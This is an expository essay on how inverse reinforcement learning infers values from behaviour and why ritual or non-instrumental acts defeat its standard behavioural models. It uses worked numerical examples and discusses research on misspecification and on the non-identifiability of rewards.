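# Inverse reinforcement learning when behaviour is ritual or non-instrumental

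## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes and what ritual is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person or other agent values from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical goal, and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it by trial and error. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Inferring values from behaviour requires some assumption about how values produce behaviour, and the usual one is that people choose efficient means to outcomes they want.

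Much human behaviour fits that view badly. People bow, circle shrines, shake hands, dance, and lay a holiday table in the same order as their grandparents did. They do these things deliberately and very regularly, yet an onlooker often cannot identify any result of them.

### The decision problem and three models of the demonstrator

IRL researchers usually describe the world as a Markov decision process, written as a tuple (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ) in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). For a person laying a table for dinner, each state in the set S is one arrangement of plates, glasses and cutlery, some on the table and some still in the cupboard. The set A holds the available actions, such as carrying a plate or folding a napkin. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state after an action, since a plate usually ends up where the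 person puts it but is occasionally dropped. The probabilities of the starting arrangements are given by μ₀. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, perhaps +10 when the table becomes ready and −1 for every trip to the cupboard. The discount rate γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

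A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state; it is this person's way of laying tables. A trajectory ξ is one evening's run of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An optimal policy maximizes the expected return. Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An IRL algorithm is typically given everything in the tuple except R, along with the behaviour of a person called the demonstrator, and searches for an R that accounts for that behaviour.

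The search needs a behavioural model, a map from reward functions to policies. Most algorithms use one of three. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that the demonstrator's policy maximises the expected value of G(ξ). Ng and Russell built their algorithms on it, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls it the demonstration-by-expert assumption. Under this assumption, a single pointless trip to the cupboard rules out a reward function that fits the rest of the evening.

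Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate trace to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), makes room for slips:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q∗(s, a))

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best one. Suppose carrying all the forks in one trip has a Q∗ of 10 and carrying them one at a time has a Q∗ of 8. The demonstrator carries them all in one trip about 88% of the time when β is 1, about 55% when β is 0.1, and 50% when β is 0.

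The third model, maximum causal entropy, comes from Ziebart (2010). Here the demonstrator's policy maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ₊₁)))]

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice of action is, and α is its weight. The policy trades reward against keeping options open, and at α = 0 the formula collapses into plain optimality. The result also has an exponential form. The difference from Boltzmann rationality is that the values inside the exponential take the demonstrator's future randomness into account, whereas Q∗ supposes perfect play from the next step on.

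The exponential rule can describe a person who makes mistakes or one who has private reasons, and this ambiguity will matter for ritual. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with an older economics literature that arrives at the same choice probabilities. They point out that an optimal policy is normally deterministic, so a true optimiser's behaviour should never vary, but real people's behaviour does. Economists explain this variation by supposing that the demonstrator responds to circumstances the analyst cannot observe.

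All three models still rank actions by expected reward. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the Boltzmann rule to infer people's goals, states that the rule can account only for departures from optimality that are not systematic. It can account for someone forgetting the salt once a month, but not for someone performing the same unexplained step at the same point of every dinner, because that step is systematic and not a mistake.

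### Copying behaviour and learning what someone values

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. One use of IRL is imitation, where a wrong reward function does no harm if the resulting behaviour is right. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

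The other use is to find out what the demonstrator wants, so the reward function is itself the result. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want from a car and used those preferences to compute what owners would do under untried tax rates. Preferences that fitted past purchases but weren't the owners' real ones would have been useless for this.

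Ritual causes problems mainly when inverse reinforcement learning is used to learn what people care about, rather than just to imitate them. A robot that only has to lay a Passover table as the family lays it can manage with a nonsensical reward function, provided it produces the right moves. But if the family is travelling and half the dishes are missing, what the robot should do depends on whether they care about the positions of the dishes, the order of the steps, doing it together, or something else. Imitation can also require the right reward. According to Rawat and Rust, engineers use inferred rewards to train machines for situations outside the demonstrations, and in those situations a machine meant only to imitate needs the reward to be right too.

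In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the wider aim of having machines learn what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. They assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, partly on the intuition that most humans can learn each other's. That intuition is less reliable for ritual. According to the review *Religion and Morality*, anthropologists have often found that participants cannot say why they perform their own ceremonies and appeal only to tradition or the ancestors.

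### What counts as ritual

*The Psychology of Rituals* (Hobson, Schroeder, Risen and two colleagues, 2018) defines a ritual as a predefined sequence of actions that is rigid, formal and repetitive, belongs to a larger system of symbols and meaning, and contains elements with no direct instrumental purpose. The paper gives the example of setting a table. On an ordinary night the exact place of a fork doesn't matter as long as people can eat, but at a Passover Seder certain items must be put in precise places and used at exact times. The symbolism is part of what makes the sequence a ritual. Without it, the paper notes, the 21-gun salute at a military funeral would be a group of soldiers firing into the air.

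Psychologists call the missing link between step and result causal opacity. In the encyclopedia entry *Ritual*, Sosis (2025) says that observers cannot intuit how the performance causes its outcome. *Religion and Morality* makes the stronger claim that in ritual nobody could specify the link in physical terms, even in principle. The two versions differ when an onlooker is merely ignorant. Someone who knows nothing about baking cannot see why a baker folds the dough, so the folding is opaque by the first version but not by the second, because the baker's reason is physical.

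Many rituals have a stated aim, such as healing a patient or keeping witches away. They are opaque because their steps do not serve sub-goals that add up to that aim, as the steps of ordinary actions do. Boyer (2021), in *Why Ritualized Behavior?*, reprints an article written with Pierre Liénard that collects examples: people wash instruments that are already clean, enter a room only to leave it, pass a chicken from hand to hand in a circle, or walk round a temple seven times.

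Some scholars define ritual by its stated aim instead. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) uses a working definition of ritual as ineffective technology, meaning practices that people use to pursue concrete results but that, according to modern science, cannot produce them. Under this definition, a rain dance is instrumental action based on a false belief, and an IRL method could in principle model it as efficient behaviour under a mistaken transition function. The definition excludes weddings and sporting events, where there is no mistaken belief to infer.

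A deeper objection is that the word may not pick out one thing. "Ritual is not a proper scientific object", write Boyer and Liénard (2020), in *Ingredients of 'Rituals' and Their Cognitive Underpinnings*. They argue that the label covers several distinct mechanisms in various combinations, and they name four:

- norms that script an action;
- the use of interactions to signal membership of a group and loyalty to it;
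- magical claims that draw on intuitions about contagion;
- a particular way of handling the flow of behaviour, which they call ritualized behaviour.

Boyer compares trying to define ritual to trying to settle what counts as a fire, when the useful work is studying the chemistry of combustion.

Others defend ritual as a category. Hobson and colleagues argue that all types of ritual share a psychological basis, and Legare and Nielsen (2020), in *Ritual explained*, treat everything from simple greetings to elaborate religious ceremonies as one core human trait. The most substantial data come from Kapitány, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2020), in *Ritual morphospace revisited*. They took 651 rituals from 74 cultural groups, coded for the presence or absence of 102 features, split them randomly into two sets, and looked for clusters of features that recur together. Eleven clusters accounted for about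 half the variance in each set, and seven of them shared features across both sets. The clusters are interpretable (painful elements, joyful ones, music and dancing, blood and animal sacrifice), and a survey of 779 people in Japan, India and the United States gave partly similar results.

This shows that rituals do not vary at random, but it does little to answer Boyer and Liénard's objection. The database contains only what ethnographers had already recorded as rituals, and several different mechanisms could produce the regularities of form. The objection matters in practice for IRL because, if the mechanisms differ, no single correction to the behavioural model is likely to suit them all.

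### Five cases that look alike

Suppose a recording shows a woman moving a small empty dish from the left of the table to the right every evening before anyone eats. At least five explanations fit, and they imply different things about what she values.

She may like making the gesture, as a dancer likes dancing. If so, the movement itself is her goal, and a robot that tries to help by moving the dish for her takes away what she wanted.

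Or she is telling someone something, perhaps that a quarrel is over. Sosis regards ritual in general as a form of communication and notes that, among Americans, a firm handshake conveys more enthusiasm about a meeting than a limp one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point, though not about ritual. When a person knows that a robot is learning from her, it can be best for her to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach it, and the paper warns designers to expect this. If the dish is a message, its value lies in what the other person comes to believe.

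She may move the dish because that is how her people do it. Watson-Jones and Legare, in *The Social Functions of Group Rituals* (2016), define ritual in this way, as group conventions that a society stipulates and in which attention rests on the procedure and not on the product. Had the convention run from right to left, she would have followed that one. (Whether the acceptance she earns by conforming is simply another payoff is a further dispute.)

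A more mundane explanation is that she does it out of habit and is no longer after anything. Hobson and colleagues concede that a habit and a ritual can look identical in structure, and they say the difference is the meaning the performer attaches to the act. They add that habits may change from one performance to the next, while rituals tend to stay fixed. A long enough recording might show how much the act varies, but that would only hint at which it is, since many habits are rigid too.

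Finally, the dish may have a practical use that the camera doesn't capture, such as catching oil from a lamp that drips after dusk. Her behaviour would then be ordinary instrumental action, and mending the lamp would serve her just as well.

Real cases mix these explanations. A handshake is a convention and also carries a message. A woman who believes that the dish wards off illness regards it as a technique, but a physician would not. Boyer and Liénard's mechanisms also only partly match the five explanations. Scripted norms correspond to conventions and signals of loyalty to messages, but the magical claims don't clearly fit as either techniques or mistakes.

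### Payoffs outside the model

These cases lack a payoff only relative to the rewards and causal links that the learner's designer wrote into it, and a payoff can be missing from several parts of that specification.

In Skalse and Abate's notation, the reward function R depends on the action as well as on the states before and after it, so it can represent a person who values the movement itself. If a designer scores only the outcome, for example the final arrangement of a table, the reward function leaves that value out.

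The state can leave out information that a ritual depends on. Suppose a worshipper circles a temple seven times, but the state records only where they stand. Each point on the seventh circuit is then the same state as on the first, so no reward over positions will make the worshipper stop at seven. Barring ties, an optimal policy either circles for ever or never completes a lap. The state has to count circuits, or the policy has to depend on the whole history of actions and observations, as Leike and colleagues allow.

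The causal link may instead be missing from the transition function. Sosis observes that nobody can explain how shaking a stranger's hand eases a meeting, "even though it evidently does". Hobson and colleagues say that rituals regulate emotion, performance and social connection, but a model that tracks only crockery has no variable for any of these. Adding them is difficult because psychologists disagree about which ones motivate people. Boyer rejects the popular idea that people join collective rituals to relieve anxiety, and says they join because others, such as their elders, tell them they should.

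Very little research has tested any of this on algorithms. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that specialists know the standard behavioural models are wrong in most applications, but that little research had examined the consequences. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and it is reasonable to start by assuming that travellers want to be efficient. No published study appears to have run an IRL algorithm on recorded ritual. Claims about what such an algorithm would infer therefore rest on theorems and simulations about demonstrators who deviate from the assumed model, while claims about how to interpret ritual correctly rest on psychological experiments with people. Connecting the two requires an argument by analogy that nobody has yet checked.

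## How standard methods mistake ritual for noise or for a false goal

An invented example can show how the errors arise. Each morning a man carries a book to a shelf. Walking straight there takes 2 units of effort, while circling a table three times first brings the total to 8. An observer watches for 20 mornings, and the man takes the long route every time. The figures are calculated from the standard formulas, not measured.

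### A perfect routine fitted as noise

Suppose the designer lets the algorithm reward only one thing, the book's arrival on the shelf. Both routes earn that reward, so it cancels out, and the routes differ only by 6 units of effort. Boltzmann rationality then gives the long route a probability of

P(long) = exp(−8β) / [exp(−8β) + exp(−2β)] = 1 / (1 + exp(6β))

When β is 1, this comes to about 0.0025, and the chance of 20 long routes in a row is below 1 in 10⁵². Lowering β makes the record less improbable. The best fit is β = 0, where the two routes are equally likely and the record has a likelihood of 0.5²⁰, about 9.5 in 10 million. (A negative β would fit better still, but it describes someone who prefers worse actions, and the standard model rules it out.)

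So the algorithm treats completely regular behaviour as random. At β = 0 the reward also drops out of the formula, so every reward function explains the record equally well and the 20 mornings carry no information about what the man wants.

The tiny likelihood indicates a problem only when another model does much better, since a fair coin also gives every particular run of 20 tosses the same tiny probability. A rule that predicts the long route every morning, with no theory of what the man values, gives the record a probability of 1. A suitable reward function does nearly as well. If completing the circuits is worth 10, the net reward is 2 for the long route and −2 for the short one, before counting the shelf. At β = 1 he takes the long route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), about 0.98, so the likelihood of all 20 mornings is about 0.70, some 730,000 times the best figure without the extra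 reward. But the designer had to think of the circuits beforehand, and rewarding a whole sequence of moves creates other difficulties.

The closest published parallel is *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). A robot arm learned from demonstrations how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. It could represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers simulated a flawless demonstration of a fourth, keeping the cup away from the person's body. The algorithm assigned almost equal probability to all the objectives it could represent and put most of the probability on the lowest values of β. It had inferred a higher β from a real person's clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table. The result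 was the same when 12 volunteers guided the arm away from their own bodies.

Bobu and colleagues consider this desirable. They estimate β along with the objective and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's list of objectives is inadequate, so that the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. This is a fair defence, since going back to the prior does less harm than learning something false. But someone waving the arm about at random would also produce a low β, so a low value does not distinguish an aimless person from one whose aim is missing from the list. Bobu and colleagues also concede that a robot with a richer list may find an objective that fits moderately well and mistake the remaining misfit for slight noise. Their experiment shows what happens when a reward is missing from the list, but the volunteers had a practical aim, to avoid spilling coffee on their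 clothes, so extending the result to ritual is an inference.

### One β for everything he does

A poor fit in one part of a person's life can also distort the fit in others. Suppose the observer records 60 other choices by the same man, each between a cheap and an expensive way of doing something, with the same gap of 6, and he picks the cheap way every time. If β were fitted to these choices alone, it would grow without limit, as it should for someone who never makes a mistake.

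Suppose we fit one β to all 80 choices. A quarter of them are inefficient, so the best fit makes 1/(1 + exp(6β)) equal to 1/4, which gives β = ln(3)/6, or about 0.18. The model then predicts a mistake in a quarter of choices where the gap is 6, and in about 41% of choices where the gap is 2. This describes neither part of his behaviour, because he made no mistakes in the other 60 choices and never varied his morning walk.

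The low β also weakens what the algorithm can learn about his ordinary tastes. Suppose he picks tea over coffee, and the algorithm is comparing the hypothesis that tea is worth 6 more to him than coffee with the hypothesis that it is worth 6 less. At β = 1, that choice favours the first hypothesis by about 403 to 1. At β = 0.18, it does so by only about 3 to 1, and the algorithm would need five or six such choices to get the same evidence. The ritual has nothing to do with tea, and affects this inference only because the algorithm uses the same β for both.

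An obvious repair is to use more than one β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate value for each kind of feedback a person gives a robot, such as demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β when people compare pairs of outputs from an AI model, so that judgements likely to be faithful count for more. Either method would protect the 60 efficient choices if something marked the morning walk as a different kind of behaviour. The walk would still get a β of 0, so the ritual would remain unexplained.

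### Learning to value the floor

The opposite error appears when the designer holds β fixed and allows rewards for being in particular places. The algorithm then infers that the man likes being on the floor around the table. Suppose β stays at 1 and that floor is divided into four squares. Each circuit crosses all four, so three circuits make 12 crossings, each with a penalty of 0.5. If each crossing also has a reward of about 0.83, the rewards total 10, and the likelihood of the record is 0.70, the same as when the reward of 10 was for the circuits themselves.

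The inferred reward predicts his route tomorrow very well. But Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, warn that predicting behaviour well doesn't guarantee that you have inferred the preferences behind it. If the family moves the table next door, a man who cares about circling it will follow it there, but under the inferred reward he would keep pacing the spot where it stood. That reward also gives a fourth circuit a net 1.33, so a robot acting on his behalf would recommend one, and then a fifth. If standing still carries no penalty, the robot would earn more reward by keeping him beside the table indefinitely.

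The size of the inferred reward also means little. With two routes to choose from and β fixed, the likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the reward for each square grows, so 20 identical mornings set no upper limit on that reward. The algorithm's estimate comes mostly from its prior or from a penalty on large rewards, so it does not measure how much he would mind missing his walk.

Bobu and colleagues saw this kind of error in their experiments. In one, the volunteers again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to stay far from the laptop. From such a path, the algorithm inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. In another, the robot could represent only distance from the table, and a person kept pushing its arm to hold a cup upright. With β fixed, the robot learned false weights for distance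 from the table, and its path oscillated. When it estimated β instead, it largely ignored the pushes.

Estimating β therefore helps only when no feature in the reward function correlates with what the person cares about. Rituals offer many such correlations, because every ceremony happens at a particular place and time, with particular people holding particular objects. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward for any of these features instead of the person's actual reason.

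An algorithm can also infer a false goal if it is wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a grocery shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because, in effect, she could not judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she could will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. In the most extreme case, such a robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The man with the book may be in a similar position. If the direct walk is not done in his family, he never rejected it, and an algorithm that counts it as a rejected option will try to explain his behaviour by some reward associated with the floor.

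Common advice is to err towards a low β. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β harms reward inference more than underestimating it. They also proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that slight underestimation is safer, especially with few demonstrations. In the man's case, a low β makes the algorithm less likely to wrongly infer that he values floorboards, but also less likely to learn anything from his walk.

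Careful measurement of β could even make the false goal more likely. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase by giving a person a known goal and seeing how well he pursues it. In a study with seven users, β values fitted this way worked better than the default of 1 for demonstrations. But the man with the book would presumably do well on calibration tasks and so get a high β. If the algorithm then used that β to interpret his mornings, it would give shelf-only rewards almost no probability and favour any available reward that made the long route worth taking.

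### What each standard method returns

The standard methods differ in how they choose among reward functions, and each goes wrong on the same 20 mornings in its own way.

**Strict optimality.** *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. If the efforts of 2 and 8 are fixed and only the shelf can earn a reward, no function qualifies, because no reward for reaching the shelf makes the longer route better than the shorter one. If the efforts are also unknown, far too many functions qualify, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

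Ng and Russell therefore add ways to choose among the candidates. One, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Suppose the state includes the number of completed circuits, so that a fixed policy can stop after three. The sparsest way to justify the walk is then a single reward at the spot where the third circuit ends. Under this reward, the first two circuits are a means of getting to the third, and the whole ritual is treated as a way to reach that spot.

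**Bayesian IRL.** Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. Written with β for their confidence parameter, the rule is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ exp(β Q∗(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Zᵢ

P(R) is the prior probability of the reward function, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1.

This method can learn a ritual quickly if its prior includes the right reward. Suppose the designer includes the reward of 10 for the circuits but gives it prior odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to a reward for the shelf alone. At β = 1, each observed morning multiplies those odds by about 397, so after two mornings they are roughly 158 to 1 in favour of the circuits. But if the prior gives that reward a probability of zero, it stays at zero however many mornings are observed.

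Ramachandran and Amir's modelling choices tend to leave out the hypothesis that an action is valued for itself. They attach rewards to states alone to avoid overfitting, since data on the value of actions are usually thin. If states record only position, such a reward can express a preference for being in a particular place but not for walking in circles there. For planning problems, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few, the goals, have high ones. This is sensible for a treasure hunt, but it assumes in advance that the point of an action is where it leads.

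More data do not necessarily help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, and shows that the resulting bias persists however many demonstrations the algorithm receives. Getting β wrong is a mild case of this because it only rescales the reward, whereas putting the reward on the floor instead of the circuits changes what is rewarded.

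**Maximum-entropy feature matching.** Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path by a list of features, f. The algorithm counts how much of each feature the demonstrator's paths contain on average. Among all probability distributions over paths with the same averages, it picks the one with the highest entropy, so that it assumes as little else as possible. The result has the form

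p(ξ) ∝ exp(−wᵀf(ξ))

where the weights w act as costs. They applied this to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis, with features such as the type of road and the number of lanes.

For the man with the book, the answer depends entirely on the features:

- If the only feature is arrival at the shelf, both routes match it equally well. The highest-entropy choice is an even split, so the algorithm again describes him as tossing a coin.
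- If the feature is effort, his average is 8, and only a man who always takes the long route matches that. The weight on effort turns negative and grows until some penalty stops it. He appears to enjoy exertion.
- If the feature is visits to the floor around the table, the same thing happens with the floor as the attraction.

Another weakness appears when more routes are available. Suppose he can make anything from zero to six circuits, each taking 2 units of effort, and visits to the floor remain a feature. He always makes three, so his average is three. The highest-entropy distribution with that average gives each of the seven possibilities equal probability. If the weight on effort stays at 1, the inferred reward for each square is exactly 0.5, which cancels the effort of crossing it. The algorithm matches his average but predicts three circuits only one time in seven.

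Ziebart and colleagues give the same guarantee of near-expert performance as Abbeel and Ng, but the guarantee holds only if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If a man cares about doing exactly three circuits, no weighting of floor visits can reproduce his reward.

### Why repeated deviation is not noise

Boltzmann rationality favours better actions, so the worse of two options can never have a probability above one half, whatever the value of β. The model also treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change with time or with what he did before, and they conclude that his observed actions are independent given the reward. Under this assumption, a mistake on Monday does not change the probability of a mistake on Tuesday.

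Genuine slips do behave somewhat like random noise. Over a long record, better choices outnumber them and they point in no consistent direction, so more data help the algorithm infer the right goal. But a deviation that recurs in the same form every day doesn't average out. More data then only strengthen the algorithm's wrong conclusion, either that the man acts at random or that he values the floor.

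Assuming that the man is still learning does not explain his long routes either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models someone who is unable to optimise, not someone who is learning or exploring. The paper instead models a person whose estimate of the rewards approaches the truth over time. If the man were learning in this way, his long routes should become rarer, but he takes as many in the last week as in the first.

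*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how to infer preferences when bias or ignorance makes people deviate systematically from optimal choices. Its opening example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as a preference plus random error may predict it very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

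Their remedy is to build the bias into the behavioural model. The simulated person still chooses by the exponential rule, but may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then change his mind on the thirtieth day. A "naive" planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it. The algorithm infers the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and level of noise together.

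The test cases involve someone walking through a small town to find lunch. A naive planner sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop, and a standard algorithm treats this detour as wasted effort.

In one case the same person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café on a third occasion. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café visit only as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

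They also asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated several explanations of a new walk. Yielding to temptation scored highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation for the detour. In the second, participants knew nothing about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the naive route and 40 for the detour. They often suggested that the walker did not know a nearer shop was open, or wrongly believed that a noodle shop was open. The model's three leading types of explanation for each route matched the participants'.

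The third experiment showed 50 people the three lunches, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that most people would make that judgement. It is better evidence that people do not simply assume the most frequent choice is the most valued, since about half of them picked the café even though the walker went there less often.

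Tuning β might partly make up for the lack of a detailed model of each bias. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, who attended only to the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic about outcomes. A fitted β gave better results than the default for the first two biases but did not help with optimism, and it often fell well short of an algorithm given the true bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational can give worse results than skipping the inference and keeping the prior. An algorithm that models the bias correctly can even learn more from such a person than from a perfectly rational one.

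All this work is weak on ritual because every simulated person is still trying to reach an outcome and is only going about it badly. Hyperbolic discounting cannot explain the man's circuits, which take effort now and delay his reaching the shelf. A false belief could explain them, if he wrongly thought that the direct way was blocked. An algorithm equipped only with these biases would probably settle on that explanation and then offer to correct him.

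Evans and colleagues' participants had a similar inclination. They rated the possibility that the walker took the detour simply because they liked a long walk, which would make walking its own purpose, below the possibility that the walker was avoiding temptation. However, the walker had a doughnut shop to avoid, whereas the man with the book has only a table, which offers no comparable temptation.

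## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

Each of these errors arose because the designer wrongly specified the behavioural model, the list of possible rewards, or the options open to the person in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot instead work out the reward and the behavioural model together from a record of behaviour, however long the record is.

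### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, their term for the behavioural model, which includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already has the exact policy π. It can then predict what the person will do in any state, so further observation would add nothing.

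Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with the behaviour. Since R could be any reward function, the behaviour rules none of them out.

IRL has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of preferences, so it does no harm. A person may have no occasion to show some of her preferences in a single environment, but observing her in others can reveal them. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recent work shows that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, if the demonstrator fits the assumed behavioural model. New environments don't help to separate the planner from the reward, because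 a planner can return any policy in those environments too.

The same problem appears in Bayesian form. To judge a reward function by the behaviour, a learner needs the probability of that behaviour given the reward:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further premise.

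A robot might still hope to act sensibly without knowing the reward. The regret of a policy is the difference between what it earns and what the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about corrupted reward signals:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret that any policy could suffer. Suppose the robot must choose once between putting an empty dish away and leaving it out, and each option is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the robot picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A robot that commits to either option risks a regret of 2, and one that tosses a fair coin still risks an expected regret of 1. This bound covers only the worst case,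 so it matters less once the learner has reason to think some rewards are more likely than others.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and the usual defence against cheats of this kind is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Here it works badly, because the cheats are among the simplest explanations available. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them:

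- (p_π, 0): nothing has any value, and the planner returns π regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes in a state and 0 for any other, and a "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is −1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three fit the behaviour. The planner p_π returns π by definition. Under R_π only the prescribed action earns 1, so the greedy planner picks it in every state. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the prescribed action now has the lowest reward and the reversed planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

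Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a compatible pair. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three pairs above, so the complexity of each is within some small number of bits, c, of that of the simplest compatible pair. Similarly, adding two minus signs to the right pair (p, R) gives (−p, −R), which is barely more complex and predicts the same behaviour but has the opposite reward.

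They also consider several fixes. Penalising running time as well as length doesn't exclude (p_π, 0), which runs about as fast as π itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours that same pair, since its reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a hybrid that used p_π in some states and the greedy planner in others could still satisfy it.

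The other half of their case, which they present as a conjecture, is that the pair a sensible person would endorse is probably longer than these. If someone is biased, the pair has to specify how biased, and in which situations. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to contain such figures. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. They claim that intuitions about rationality differ between cultures, citing among others the archaeologist Joanna Brück, whose 1999 article *Ritual and rationality* concerns problems of interpretation in European archaeology.

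### Two accounts of the same ceremony

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate but do not apply them to ritual, so the application here extends their result. For most behaviour the pairs are absurd, since nobody believes that a commuter places no value on reaching the office or that she enjoys each turn of the steering wheel for itself. But people seriously explain ritual in two of these ways. A participant who says only that the ancestors did it this way seems to describe (p_π, 0), a script followed for no reward. A dancer who dances for the sake of dancing seems to describe (p_g, R_π), with a reward for each prescribed act. The reversed pair remains absurd, because it describes someone who dislikes every gesture and performs it for that reason, unlike a bored wedding guest, who puts up with the ceremony to keep a friend.

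Experiments could answer some questions about the woman who moves an empty dish across the table every evening. As with the man who circles a table, moving the furniture could show whether she cares about the spot or the gesture. But no experiment can separate the script from the reward for each act. If the dish breaks and she buys another, she may love the gesture, or she may be following a script that prescribes a replacement. If she refuses money to skip an evening, this shows that she values the gesture more than the money only if we assume that people accept an offer unless they prefer what they would give up, which is an assumption about her planner.

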